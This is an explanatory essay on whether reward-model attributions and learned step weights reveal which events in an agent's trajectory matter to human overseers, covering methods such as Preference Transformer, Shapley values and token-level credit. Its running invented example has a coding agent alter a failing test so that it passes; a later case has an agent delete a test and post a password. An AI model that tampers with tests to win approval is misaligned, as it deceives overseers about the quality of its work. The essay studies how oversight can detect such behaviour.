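# Can Reward Models Reveal Which Events Overseers Care About?

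## What it means for an event to matter to an overseer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior. People compare or rate samples of what a system did. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and the system then learns to behave in ways that score well on the reward model. The person who judges is called the overseer, or the rater if their job is to label data. They judge either a trajectory, which is the ordered record of what an agent saw and did, or a segment, which is a stretch of a trajectory.

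An overseer usually gives a single judgment on everything an agent did, even if the agent took hundreds of steps. Some of those steps affected the judgment and most probably didn't, but nobody can tell which from the judgment alone. Looking inside the reward model might help. Some methods give each part of an input a number, called an attribution, that is meant to measure how much the part contributed to a model's output. If a reward model has learned to predict overseers' judgments, its attributions may point to the events that overseers cared about, where an event is a step or short run of steps that could affect a judgment.

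### One label, many steps

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), set out the method that much later work follows. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one, called a tie, or said they couldn't compare them. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. The database stored the two clips and the choice, but not the reason for it. The missing reason hardly matters for clips that short, because there is little doubt about what the contractor was reacting to.

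To turn choices into rewards, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it in two moves. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ then lets the score $r_i$ take any value, positive or negative. For trajectories, the score of a segment $\sigma$ is the sum of the rewards of its steps:

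$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observed at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what it did. Training adjusts the reward function $r$ to minimize cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the choice the rater made. With three steps per segment, the arithmetic looks like this:

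- Segment A has rewards 2, 0, 0 and segment B has 1, 0, 0. The sums are 2 and 1, so A wins with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1) \approx 0.73$.
- Give A the rewards 0, 0, 2 instead. The sum is still 2, and A still wins with probability 0.73.

A preference label constrains each clip's total reward but not how that total is divided among the steps. Christiano and colleagues met a mild form of this problem. When clips have equal length, adding the same constant to every step's reward changes no prediction, so they fixed the average reward by convention. They also noted that the formula has no discounting, which amounts to assuming that the rater doesn't care when things happen within a clip. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which allows for labels that no event in the clip explains.

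*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) presents a harder version of the problem. It constructs pairs of reward functions that yield exactly the same preferences between segments but recommend different actions. The construction works when the labels don't show how much better the winning segment was. More varied data help. The fit can separate the rewards of two events if some trajectories contain only the first and others only the second, but not if the events nearly always occur together.

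Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, treated the problem as multiple instance learning, in which each training example is a bag of items and only the bag has a label. They also questioned whether a trajectory's value is just the sum of the values of its steps. In one of their simulated tasks, a treasure gives no reward unless the agent has first collected a key, so the reward can't be credited to either step alone. People plausibly judge this way too, for example when a reviewer who has just watched an agent tamper with a test reads its cheerful summary differently. The plain sum is still used, for example as the starting point of *PrefMoE* (2026).

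The stretches of work that a single rating covers have grown longer. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied people doing their everyday programming with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. After each piece of work, from the user's command to the moment the agent stopped, the chat window showed a prompt to rate it from one to five stars. The record of one such piece of work, called a trajectory, can easily run to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Users rated only about 5% of interactions, so over 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users produced 1,747 rated trajectories.

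In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, which uses data from real use of coding agents, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that feedback tends to come at the end of an interaction rather than when the user first felt pleased or annoyed. They add that a rating may reflect a surface impression, an accidental click or a bug that the user found late. Feedback on shorter segments would narrow down which event the user was reacting to, and *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) treats segment length as adjustable, from one signal per episode to one per step. But if a segment is longer than one step, its feedback still doesn't show which event within it mattered.

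### Importance as the effect of a replacement

In an invented example, a coding agent (1) reads the code, (2) alters a failing test so that it passes, (3) fixes a real bug, (4) runs the tests and (5) writes a clear summary. A rater who sees this trajectory approves of it with probability 0.30. Approval is a probability here because the same rater might decide differently on another day.

Replacing event 2 with something neutral, such as the agent opening the test file and leaving it unchanged, raises the probability of approval from 0.30 to 0.80 if everything else stays the same. Replacing event 5 instead with a bare statement that the work is finished lowers the probability to 0.20. Replacing any of the other three events leaves it at 0.30.

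An event's importance to a rater is this change in the probability of approval when a neutral event takes its place:

$$I_k = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{event } k \text{ replaced}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{original})$$

Event 2, with importance +0.50, counted heavily against the agent, and event 5, with importance −0.10, counted slightly in its favor. If approval means beating some fixed standard, these numbers can be converted into Bradley-Terry rewards, because the log-odds of approval then move one for one with the summed reward. A reward model that matched this rater would score event 2 about 2.2 units below its neutral substitute and event 5 about 0.5 above its own.

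*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects deleting a step because that puts the agent in a situation unlike those it normally meets. A human reading a record with a gap has a similar difficulty, and may react to the gap itself. Replacing the event avoids the gap, but the event's importance is then always relative to the substitute. If event 2 had been replaced with the agent deleting the test, which is hardly neutral but which someone could choose, its importance score would have been very different.

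He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, define a step's effect as the difference in expected outcome between the action the agent chose and an explicitly named substitute, with everything before the step held fixed. Their outcome is whether the agent completed its task, which can differ completely from whether anyone approved. In the invented case, the bug fix is the most useful thing the agent did, but its importance to the rater is zero. He and colleagues also let the agent continue from the changed step, so later steps can change too. This matters for explaining agents because, as *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes, a step may have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because it changed what the agent chose next. But an overseer reading a finished record reacts to the events on the page, so the natural measure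 for overseers keeps the other events fixed.

### What moved the rater, what the rater says, what the model shows

Suppose someone asks this rater which events mattered, and the rater marks events 2 and 4. Someone else trains a reward model on many such judgments, computes attributions for this trajectory, and finds that event 5 has the largest.

| Event | Approval after replacement | Importance to the rater | Rater's mark | Reward model's attribution |
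|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the code | 0.30 | 0 | no | lower |
| 2. Alters a failing test | 0.80 | +0.50 | yes | lower |
| 3. Fixes a real bug | 0.30 | 0 | no | lower |
| 4. Runs the tests | 0.30 | 0 | yes | lower |
| 5. Writes a clear summary | 0.20 | −0.10 | no | highest |

Only the importance column describes what the rater depended on. The marks are the rater's own account of it. This rater is right about the altered test, wrong about the test run (event 4), and says nothing about the summary. The mistake is understandable, since careful reviewers are supposed to care about whether the tests were run.

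Real testimony seems similarly mixed. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI responses with how they rated 29,347 responses. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey didn't ask about, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities it did ask about. But people who wrote that they wanted shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, so a concrete statement can carry information that a general one lacks.

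The attribution column describes the reward model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version, in which an input token's attribution is the change in the model's output when a baseline that stands for "absent" replaces the token. This is nearly the definition of importance above, with a model in place of the rater. But a model can predict the rater's judgment from things that didn't cause it.

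The OpenHands study has a good example. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues trained models to predict the star ratings from 15 features of a session, and the most important features were the sentiment of the user's messages and whether the agent had pushed code to the repository. When they read through 20 low-rated sessions, they found that bad moods and long exchanges often followed from concrete failures such as failed tests and missing dependencies. An irritated message helps to predict a low rating, and it is not what irritated the user. (The predictions were weak in any case, with a correlation of at most 0.29 with the actual ratings.)

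In the study of explanations, faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model or person actually depended on, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws this distinction for models and gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the same concern about language models' explanations of their own answers, since a persuasive explanation can make an incorrect answer harder to catch.

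Madsen and colleagues turn faithfulness into two checkable conditions. The attributions must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens to the output when someone intervenes on the input, and the interventions must be of a kind included in the model's training. Most tests are less direct. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers rely on proxies with differing assumptions, that the proxies' results can vary across tasks and models, and that validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

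Both terms apply to raters as well as models. The mark on event 4 is plausible but unfaithful. The attribution on event 5 will look plausible to anyone who suspects that raters are swayed by polish. It may also be faithful to the reward model, if that model relies on summaries, but it would still mislead anyone who took it as an account of the rater.

### What an auditor would do with the answer

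A feedback audit checks what a set of human judgments rewards and whether they should reward it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that there is a general reason to do one, because people often answer without holding a real opinion or construct a preference on the spot from cues in the question. They say this is common for the value judgments that matter most in alignment.

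*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) audits seven datasets in this way, at the level of whole responses. Its method finds recurring differences between paired responses, has a language model describe each difference, and estimates how each one affects raters' choices when length is held constant. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and users often favored toxic content. Relabeling the harmful examples improved safety on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing overall performance.

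Movva and colleagues add that they can't be sure these features caused the votes. A correlation may still be enough to forecast what training will teach, because a model can learn from a feature that merely goes along with approval. But new instructions meant to change how raters judge will only help if they address what the raters are reacting to.

In the invented case, an auditor who knew each event's true importance could leave the rater's response to the altered test alone, because a developer would want that response. The rater missed the bug fix, and an instruction to read the code changes before judging might correct that. The summary gained approval that the work didn't earn. This effect is small in one trajectory, but over many thousands it is a steady push toward polished summaries. The auditor could correct labels where the summary tipped the decision, or have raters judge the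 work before they see the summary. An auditor who had only the attributions would start with the summary and might never learn that the rater objects to tampering. If the auditor had only the rater's marks, they would learn about the tampering but not about the summary's effect.

There are two ways to find out which events matter to an overseer. One is to infer them from the reward model, as Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) do in *Preference Transformer*, whose model learns a weight for each step along with its reward. This works only if attributions describe what the reward model computes, and if the model's output depends on the same events as the overseer's judgment. The other is to ask people directly, as in *Tell me why* (2024), where they add explanations of individual steps to their preference labels. This works only if raters know what influenced their preferences.

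## The case for reading event weights from models of whole trajectories

The Bradley-Terry formula with summed rewards weights every step of a clip equally, but people probably don't judge that way. If a rater watches a robot walk steadily for two seconds and then land on its back, the landing likely determines their judgment. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research on how strongly remarkable moments influence later judgments (the peak-end rule is the best-known result). They also cite an eye-tracking study in which video game players reacted more slowly, and moved their eyes more, in states that could lead to a large reward or penalty.

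Suppose a model trained to predict raters' choices does so well for many kinds of trajectories. Raters choose differently when there is a fall, so the model couldn't predict their choices well if it treated a fall like any other step. Something in the model must therefore serve the same function as the rater's weighting. If the designers represent that weighting explicitly in the network, anyone can look it up for any trajectory, including ones that nobody has rated.

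Raters don't have to answer any extra questions for this method because every label helps to fit the weights, even one collected years ago or one that records only which clip was better. A developer could train such a model on the OpenHands star ratings, for example. The method also doesn't rely on raters to know or admit what influenced them, so it could detect an influence they never mention, such as a polished summary.

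### How Preference Transformer computes a weight

Preference Transformer takes a segment of 100 time steps, or about three seconds of video, and produces a reward and a weight for each step.

1. A causal transformer reads the states and actions in order. "Causal" means that each position can use only itself and earlier positions. The result is a vector $x_t$ for each step, which summarizes everything up to step $t$.
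2. A linear map turns $x_t$ into a single number, the reward $\hat r_t$. Because $x_t$ contains the history, the same movement can earn a different reward depending on what came before it.
3. Two more linear maps turn each $x_t$ into a query vector $q_t$ and a key vector $k_t$. For each query, an attention layer takes the dot product with the keys of all $H$ steps and rescales the results so that they are positive and sum to one. This layer covers the full segment, so a late step can change the weight of an early one.
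4. The weight $w_t$ is the attention that step $t$ receives, averaged over all the queries.

In symbols, if $a_{it}$ is the share of attention that query $i$ gives to step $t$, then

$$a_{it} = \frac{e^{\langle q_i, k_t\rangle}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\langle q_i, k_{t'}\rangle}}, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} a_{it}, \qquad \text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t \hat r_t$$

The Bradley-Terry formula then uses the two segments' scores in place of the plain sums. Training fits the rewards and the weights together with the same cross-entropy penalty as before, using only the raters' choices as data.

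Suppose a robot walks, stumbles and walks on, with rewards 1, −2 and 1. The attention weights from the three queries are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Averaging them gives weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so the score is 0.2 − 1.4 + 0.1 = −1.1. This segment is preferred to one that scores 0 with probability 0.25. With equal weights, its score would be 0 and the probability would be 0.50.

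The attention layer lets the weight of an event depend on the rest of the segment. A stumble can count for a lot in an uneventful segment but for little in one that also contains a fall. A fixed weight for each kind of event would add nothing to the older model, since a plain sum can already give a stumble a large negative reward.

The stumble's weight of 0.7 marks it as influential but doesn't show whether it counted for or against the agent. An auditor would need to know this in the invented coding case, where the altered test counted against the agent and the clear summary counted for it. The product $w_t \hat r_t$ does have a sign, and is −1.4 for the stumble, but it is meaningful only relative to a baseline that the labels don't supply. Because the weights sum to one, adding a constant to every reward still changes no prediction. If the constant is 2, the rewards in the example become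 3, 0 and 3, and the stumble's product becomes zero. The labels don't fix the weights either.

### What the benchmark scores test

Kim and colleagues labeled the clips themselves. Their main test was AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal. They answered 100 queries per dataset for a medium-sized maze and 1,000 per dataset for a large one. For two simulated robots that hop or walk, and for a robot arm, they answered 100 or 500 per dataset. Most of the twelve datasets took at most ten minutes each to label, and the rest took one to two hours each.

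They then trained agents on the rewards each model had learned and measured how well the agents did the task. For comparison, they used a model that scores each step separately and a version of Early and colleagues' model, which uses an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries memory from step to step. Both models add up rewards with equal weights. They also repeated the experiment with a scripted labeler, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher total task reward. The table gives average scores. In the mazes and walking robot tasks, a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The robot arm's score is its success rate in percent.

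| Task and labeler | Each step separately | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| AntMaze, scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Walking and hopping, human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Walking and hopping, scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm, human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| Robot arm, scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

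With human labels, Preference Transformer has the best average of the three learned models on every group of tasks, and by a wide margin on AntMaze. The two simpler models do worse with human labels than with scripted ones in every group, while Preference Transformer loses at most 3 points. This fits the idea that people respond to something a plain sum of step rewards doesn't capture.

That something could be history, though, rather than unequal weighting. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a scripted labeler prefers a robot that is closer to the goal but has flipped over, and the human doesn't. They also trained a one-legged robot to do double backflips from 300 human labels. A model that scored each step separately failed to teach this, because the reward has to depend on how many rotations the robot has already made. Both examples call for a reward that depends on the past, but neither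 requires weights.

The scripted results on AntMaze are harder to explain by weighting. The scripted labeler is built to count every step equally, so there are no unequal weights to find, yet Preference Transformer still scored 50.0 against 26.3 and 39.0. Kim and colleagues suggest that its use of history produces a reward that is easier to learn from. They may well be right, in which case some of its lead with human labels could have the same cause. The LSTM comparison can't separate the two explanations, because the LSTM differs from Preference Transformer in both network type and weighting.

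A more basic problem with using these scores as evidence about the weights is that the agent receives only $\hat r_t$ when it trains. The weights $w_t$ help to fit the rewards, but agent training doesn't use them directly, which Kim and colleagues list as future work. An agent could therefore do very well even if the weights were a poor guide to what the labelers noticed.

### Spikes at critical events

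The direct evidence about the weights is visual. Kim and colleagues plot the reward and the weight over time for two AntMaze segments, one successful and one failed. The weight spikes as the robot turns right toward the goal in the successful segment and as it flips over in the failed one. The reward instead rises steadily as the robot nears the goal and drops when it flips. Supplementary videos show the weight as a colored border that brightens on heavily weighted frames, and the authors judge that the bright frames match human intent. Neither the paper nor its appendices compares the weights numerically with events that people marked.

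The plots still have some value because the labelers' written instructions are independent evidence of what they were looking for. For AntMaze, labelers were instructed to prefer the robot that reaches the goal soonest without wandering or falling, and to mark down a robot that had fallen or was heading away from the goal, even if it was nearer to the goal than the other one. A turn toward the goal and a flip are just the events that a correct weighting should pick out under these instructions. But the instructions also meant that the answer was known in advance, whereas an auditor would want to find influences that nobody had written down.

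With only two segments, the match between spikes and events could also easily be due to chance. A hundred steps of a robot crossing a maze contain many turns, slips and changes of speed, so someone who sees a spike first can usually find an event near it. In this architecture, the weight at step $t$ also attaches to $x_t$, which summarizes the whole history up to that point, so a spike may reflect something that happened earlier.

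*PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers the same kind of evidence. Its model processes states and actions separately before combining them, which gives three attention curves per segment. In a failed AntMaze run, attention to actions rises sharply at step 53, when the robot flips, and stays high until step 84 while it struggles on the ground. Another example shows that this kind of interpretation is easy to satisfy. A robot arm fails to close a window, and the attention that links states to actions rises over the first 32 steps, while the arm reaches for the handle, and rises further once the arm starts swinging aimlessly. Zhao and colleagues count both stretches as meaningful, though together they cover most of the clip.

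Their benchmark results do support one part of the argument. With only 100 human labels per task, their rerun of Preference Transformer averaged 41.1 on AntMaze, compared with 17.3 for the model that scores each step separately and 48.8 for the true reward. Preference Transformer's advantage on AntMaze therefore doesn't depend on one team's experiment, although the labels for these mazes came from Kim and colleagues' data. PrefMMT reached 56.4. It sums its step rewards without multiplying them by an explicit $w_t$, so a model evidently doesn't need a readable weight for each step to learn well from human choices.

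### Checking against known step rewards

When humans label trajectories, the true reward of each step is unknown, so a model's estimates of it can't be checked directly. Early and colleagues instead had a program label each trajectory with its total reward, so they knew the reward of every step and could check whether a model trained only on the totals had recovered it.

In the Key task, their treasure task, the agent moves around a square for up to 100 steps and earns 1 for each step in the treasure zone once it has the key. The models see the agent's position and never whether it has the key. Three of the models make an instructive comparison:

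- A network without memory scores each position separately and adds up the scores.
- An LSTM reads the whole trajectory and predicts the total directly. Early and colleagues then work out a reward for each step as the change in the predicted total when the model reads that step.
- A second LSTM produces a reward at every step during training and has to predict the total by adding them up. It also has a direct connection from each step's input to its reward.

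| Model | Error on the total | Error on single steps |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM, total predicted directly | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, rewards added up | 0.391 | 0.001 |

These are mean squared errors over ten repeats. The LSTM that predicts the total directly did so more accurately than any other model, but its error on single steps was about ten times that of the LSTM that adds up rewards. On single steps it was hardly better than the model that can't remember the key. Choosing the model that best predicted the overall judgment would therefore have meant choosing the LSTM that was worse on single steps.

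The exact ratio is uncertain. The standard errors on the two LSTMs' totals are 0.055 and 0.083, so their order on that measure could easily be chance, and the 0.010 has a standard error of 0.008. But Early and colleagues found the same weakness elsewhere, and they left this model's step errors out of their label-noise plots because those errors were so high. Errors on single steps can cancel in the total, so the underlying point doesn't depend on the ratio.

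The LSTM that adds up rewards is more encouraging for reading weights from models. It recovered the step rewards almost exactly. When Early and colleagues plotted its internal memory, the states before and after the agent picked up the key formed separate groups, so an observer could have discovered the hidden rule from the plot. The LSTM also tolerated bad labels. On nearly every measure, the researchers had to swap at least 30% of the labels before it did as badly as the memoryless model did with clean ones. Preference Transformer resembles this LSTM in that it uses its rewards and weights to make predictions during training, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards.

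However, the labels were much richer than human feedback, because each was an exact total and each task had several thousand. Early and colleagues acknowledge that people find comparisons easier to give than totals, and that human labels are scarcer and noisier. The smallest AntMaze datasets had 100 answers of "first", "second" or "equal", which provide at most about 160 bits of information for fitting both a reward function and a weighting.

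*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) addresses the narrower, more easily checked problem of finding when a trajectory became unacceptable. The labels record only whether the agent has broken a safety limit so far, and the method assumes that later good behavior can't undo a violation. The model computes the probability that the trajectory is still acceptable by multiplying one factor per step, each between 0 and 1. With factors of 0.99, 0.98, 0.10 and 0.99, the product is about 0.10, and the third step accounts for nearly all of the drop. The credit for each step is the negative logarithm of its factor, or 0.01, 0.02, 2.30 and 0.01 in this example.

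In the main experiments, simulated robots incur a cost of 0 or 1 at each step, and a trajectory becomes unacceptable when the total passes 25. The model is not given the costs or the limit. Its credit still gathers in roughly the right place, judging by two ratios that Low and colleagues present only as plots. The first is the average credit on steps with no true cost, divided by the trajectory's overall average, and it falls below 1. The second is the average credit in a five-step window, divided by the same overall average, and it rises above 1 around when the total crosses the limit.

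The main experiments used more than one label per trajectory, which made localization easier. The label was updated every 20 steps in tasks of 500 or 1,000 steps, and every 5 steps in tasks of 100 or 200. If a trajectory is acceptable at step 40 and unacceptable at step 45, the labels alone narrow the violation down to five steps, the width of the window in the test. The model still had to learn what a violation looks like, but it had far more help than an overseer's single verdict would give. Low and colleagues also trained on 5,000 trajectories with one label each, at the end. The resulting agents stayed under the limit on two of four tasks, with average costs of 16.6 and 6.2, and exceeded it on the other two, with 26.6 and 50.8. Low and colleagues don't report localization for these runs.

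Finding when a judgment changed is also different from finding which events mattered, meaning those that would change the judgment if replaced with something neutral. If a trajectory has 26 costly steps and the limit is 25, replacing any one of the 26 would make it acceptable. They are all equally important, yet the credit peaks near the last. If it has 60 costly steps, replacing any single one leaves the final verdict unchanged, yet the credit still peaks where the total crossed the limit. Low and colleagues describe the credits as surrogates that are useful for control, not as a recovery of the true costs.

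They also ran a small study in which a human labeler marked whether a running robot fell within 150 steps. TraCeS used 100 labeled trajectories per run and produced agents that stayed upright in 67% of evaluations, compared with 50% and 33% for two other methods, with only 30 evaluations per method. A fall happens at an obvious time, so this was a good opportunity to check whether the credit peaks where a person sees the fall, but they report only how often the agents stayed upright.

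### Weights from a model that never sees a judgment

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, instead get their weights from a transformer that they train to predict the environment's next state from the states and actions so far. They use its attention to each earlier step as that step's importance. They reason that people attend selectively when they evaluate behavior, probably to the moments that best summarize what happened. A moment that helps predict the rest of the trajectory could plausibly be one of these.

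The method then uses these weights to guide a separate reward model. It divides that model's predicted total reward for a segment among the steps in proportion to their attention. If the total is 10 and three steps receive attention of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, their target rewards are 1, 6 and 3. Training penalizes the reward model for departing from these targets, in addition to the usual penalty for predicting the wrong choice.

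This works well as a training aid. On a set of robot-arm tasks, Verma and Metcalf's method had an average success rate of 0.66 relative to an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE, the method they built on. Dividing the total equally among the steps did only about as well as PEBBLE, so the attention weights made a difference. On a window-opening task, their method with 20% wrong labels beat PEBBLE with no wrong labels.

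But the weights can't contain information about a particular overseer, because the model that produces them never receives a judgment. Two raters with opposite preferences would get identical weights for the same trajectory. The experiments had no human raters, since a program generated the labels from the task's reward. In the coding example, a next-state model might give weight to the altered test, which determines whether the tests pass later. But it might give just as much weight to the command that opened the project folder, which no rater would care about, because every later command depends on it.

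Verma and Metcalf say much the same. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, their model attends to the point from which the character jumps toward a rope, and they call this a critical event in the sense that it helps summarize the trajectory. They don't expect the attention to match a person's reward function, since a person may have preferences the model has no information about. When they made the attention targets so dominant that the preference labels had no influence, the reward model learned nothing useful. They leave it to future work to compare the states their model marks as important with those people focus on when giving feedback.

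## The case for splitting a language reward model's score over tokens and steps

Preference Transformer is designed to compute a weight for each step, but most reward models for text have no such weights. In these models, a transformer processes the prompt and the response, and a final layer turns its representation of the last token into one score. But anyone who has the model can run it on shortened or altered text, or look at its attention weights, and use the results to divide the score among tokens, sentences or an agent's steps.

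Most of this work aims to make training more efficient. If a language model writes 300 tokens and gets one reward at the end, the reward doesn't show which tokens earned it, and spreading it over the tokens may help. An auditor would want each token's share because, like Preference Transformer's weights, it might show what raters responded to. These methods also work on existing reward models, and they suit agents whose records are text, like the coding agent that altered a failing test.

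### Ways to divide a score

Let $R(x, y)$ be the reward model's score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The cheapest way to divide it uses attention. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take the attention weights that the last layer uses when it computes the score. They average these over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescale them so that the response's tokens share a total of one. If token $i$ has weight $\alpha_i$, its reward is

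$$r_i = \alpha_i \, R(x, y)$$

Chan and colleagues call this Attention Based Credit. The reward model computes the attention weights anyway, so the method adds almost no computation. But attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. In a response that scores −1, even the best sentence gets a negative reward. They list this as a limitation.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, instead use the change in score as the model reads each token, much as Early and colleagues got step rewards from an LSTM that predicted only totals:

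$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

These rewards can be positive or negative, and they add up to the full score minus the score of the prompt alone. They also take little compute, because the transformer already represents the text up to each token, and the final layer can turn each representation into a score. In Li and colleagues' illustration, someone asks whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and the word "Yes" gets the largest reward.

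Preference labels apply to complete responses, and ordinary training compares only final scores, so nothing in it determines what half a response should score. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) partly fixes this problem. Its model multiplies the change in score over each sentence by a learned attention weight, then adds up the results to predict which response people preferred. If the weights were all equal, the intermediate scores would cancel and leave an ordinary whole-response model. With unequal weights, the intermediate scores affect the prediction, so the labels constrain them at least somewhat. This model beat a whole-response model by 2.7% on average on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses.

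Replacement is closer to the definition of importance used for overseers. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, measure a token's influence as the change in score when a "null" token, meant to carry no content, takes its place. Their method is called P2T. It works on the token's embedding $e_i$, which is the vector that represents the token inside the model:

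$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

Here $E$ is the whole sequence of embeddings and $e_\varnothing$ is the null token's embedding. A positive $I_i$ means that the token raised the score, which is the opposite of the sign convention for $I_k$ earlier. Computing the middle expression exactly takes one extra run of the model per token. The approximation on the right multiplies the gradient, which measures how quickly the score changes as the embedding moves, by the distance to the null token. It takes one forward and one backward pass to compute for all tokens. The approximation is exact only if the score changes linearly between the two embeddings, which is a strong assumption for a neural network.

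Replacing one token at a time misses how tokens combine. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, use two methods that mask many combinations. One computes Shapley values, which come from game theory. If $v(S)$ is the score when only the parts in $S$ are present, and there are $n$ parts, the Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

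This is the average change in score from adding part $i$, taken over every order of adding the parts. The values sum to the difference between the full score and the score with everything masked. An exact calculation requires scoring $2^n$ versions of the text, which is over a million for 20 sentences. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) reduces the work by using whole phrases or sentences as the parts in longer responses, and by computing Owen values, a variant that assumes a fixed grouping of the parts. For an agent's record, the natural parts are its steps.

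The other method, LIME, fits a linear formula to the scores of masked versions:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked, and the coefficient $\phi_i$ is the part's attribution. The fit typically gives more weight to versions closer to the original.

An auditor should collect these attributions before developers prepare them for training, because the preparation often removes the sign. Koo and colleagues apply a softmax, which makes the attributions positive and makes them sum to one. P2T uses their absolute values. In the invented coding case, if a reward model matched the rater, the altered test would have the most negative attribution. A softmax would therefore give it the smallest share. Absolute values would give it the largest share but hide whether it counted for or against the agent.

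### Two violations, several correct answers

These methods can disagree even when the reward model is perfectly known. Suppose a model gives an agent's record −1 if the agent deletes a failing test, posts a password in a public log, or does both, and 0 if it does neither. In one record, the agent deletes the test and later posts the password.

Removing only the deletion leaves the score at −1, because the password is still there. Removing only the password also leaves it at −1, so each event has an influence of 0. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the events can be added. An event changes the score by −1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is −0.5. The prefix method goes through the record in order, so the score falls by 1 at the deletion and doesn't change at the password.

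| Method | Deletes the test | Posts the password | Question that the answer fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one event | 0 | 0 | Would the score have been different without this event alone? |
| Shapley value | −0.5 | −0.5 | How should the events share the total penalty? |
| Change by prefix | −1 | 0 | When did the score fall? |

LIME gives −0.5 to each event if all four possible versions count equally in the fit. The more weight the fit gives to versions close to the original, the closer both numbers get to 0. Attention Based Credit could divide the −1 in any proportion, because two models with identical scores can have different attention weights.

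All of these numbers can be correct. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent would have escaped the penalty by leaving the test alone should remove that event, which shows that it would not have. But it would be a serious mistake to read the zeros as evidence that the model doesn't penalize deleted tests. A monitor that has to stop an agent at its first violation needs the prefix result, though the same method would assign the penalty to the password if the agent had posted it first. The Shapley values at least flag both events.

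Shapley values don't reveal the rule, however. Suppose the model instead gives −1 only if *both* events occur, perhaps because it tolerates an agent that reads a password or writes to a public log but not one that does both. The Shapley values are again −0.5 each. Removing either event now raises the score by 1, so the removal method gives −1 to each, while the prefix method gives 0 and −1. To distinguish "either" from "both", an auditor needs more than a single number per event, namely the scores with each event removed alone and with both removed together.

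P2T has a further problem with the original rule because it divides each token's absolute influence by the total for its step. If two violations in the same step hide each other, their influences are near zero, and other tokens in the step can get most of the weight even though their influences are tiny.

Prefix differences can also measure changes in the agent's prospects. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward for a language model's written reasoning among segments by measuring how much more probable each one makes a reference answer and solution. A segment can therefore earn credit for making success likely before the answer appears. That is useful for training, but an overseer who reads the finished record may be reacting to something else.

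### Reward models that quote the good and bad parts

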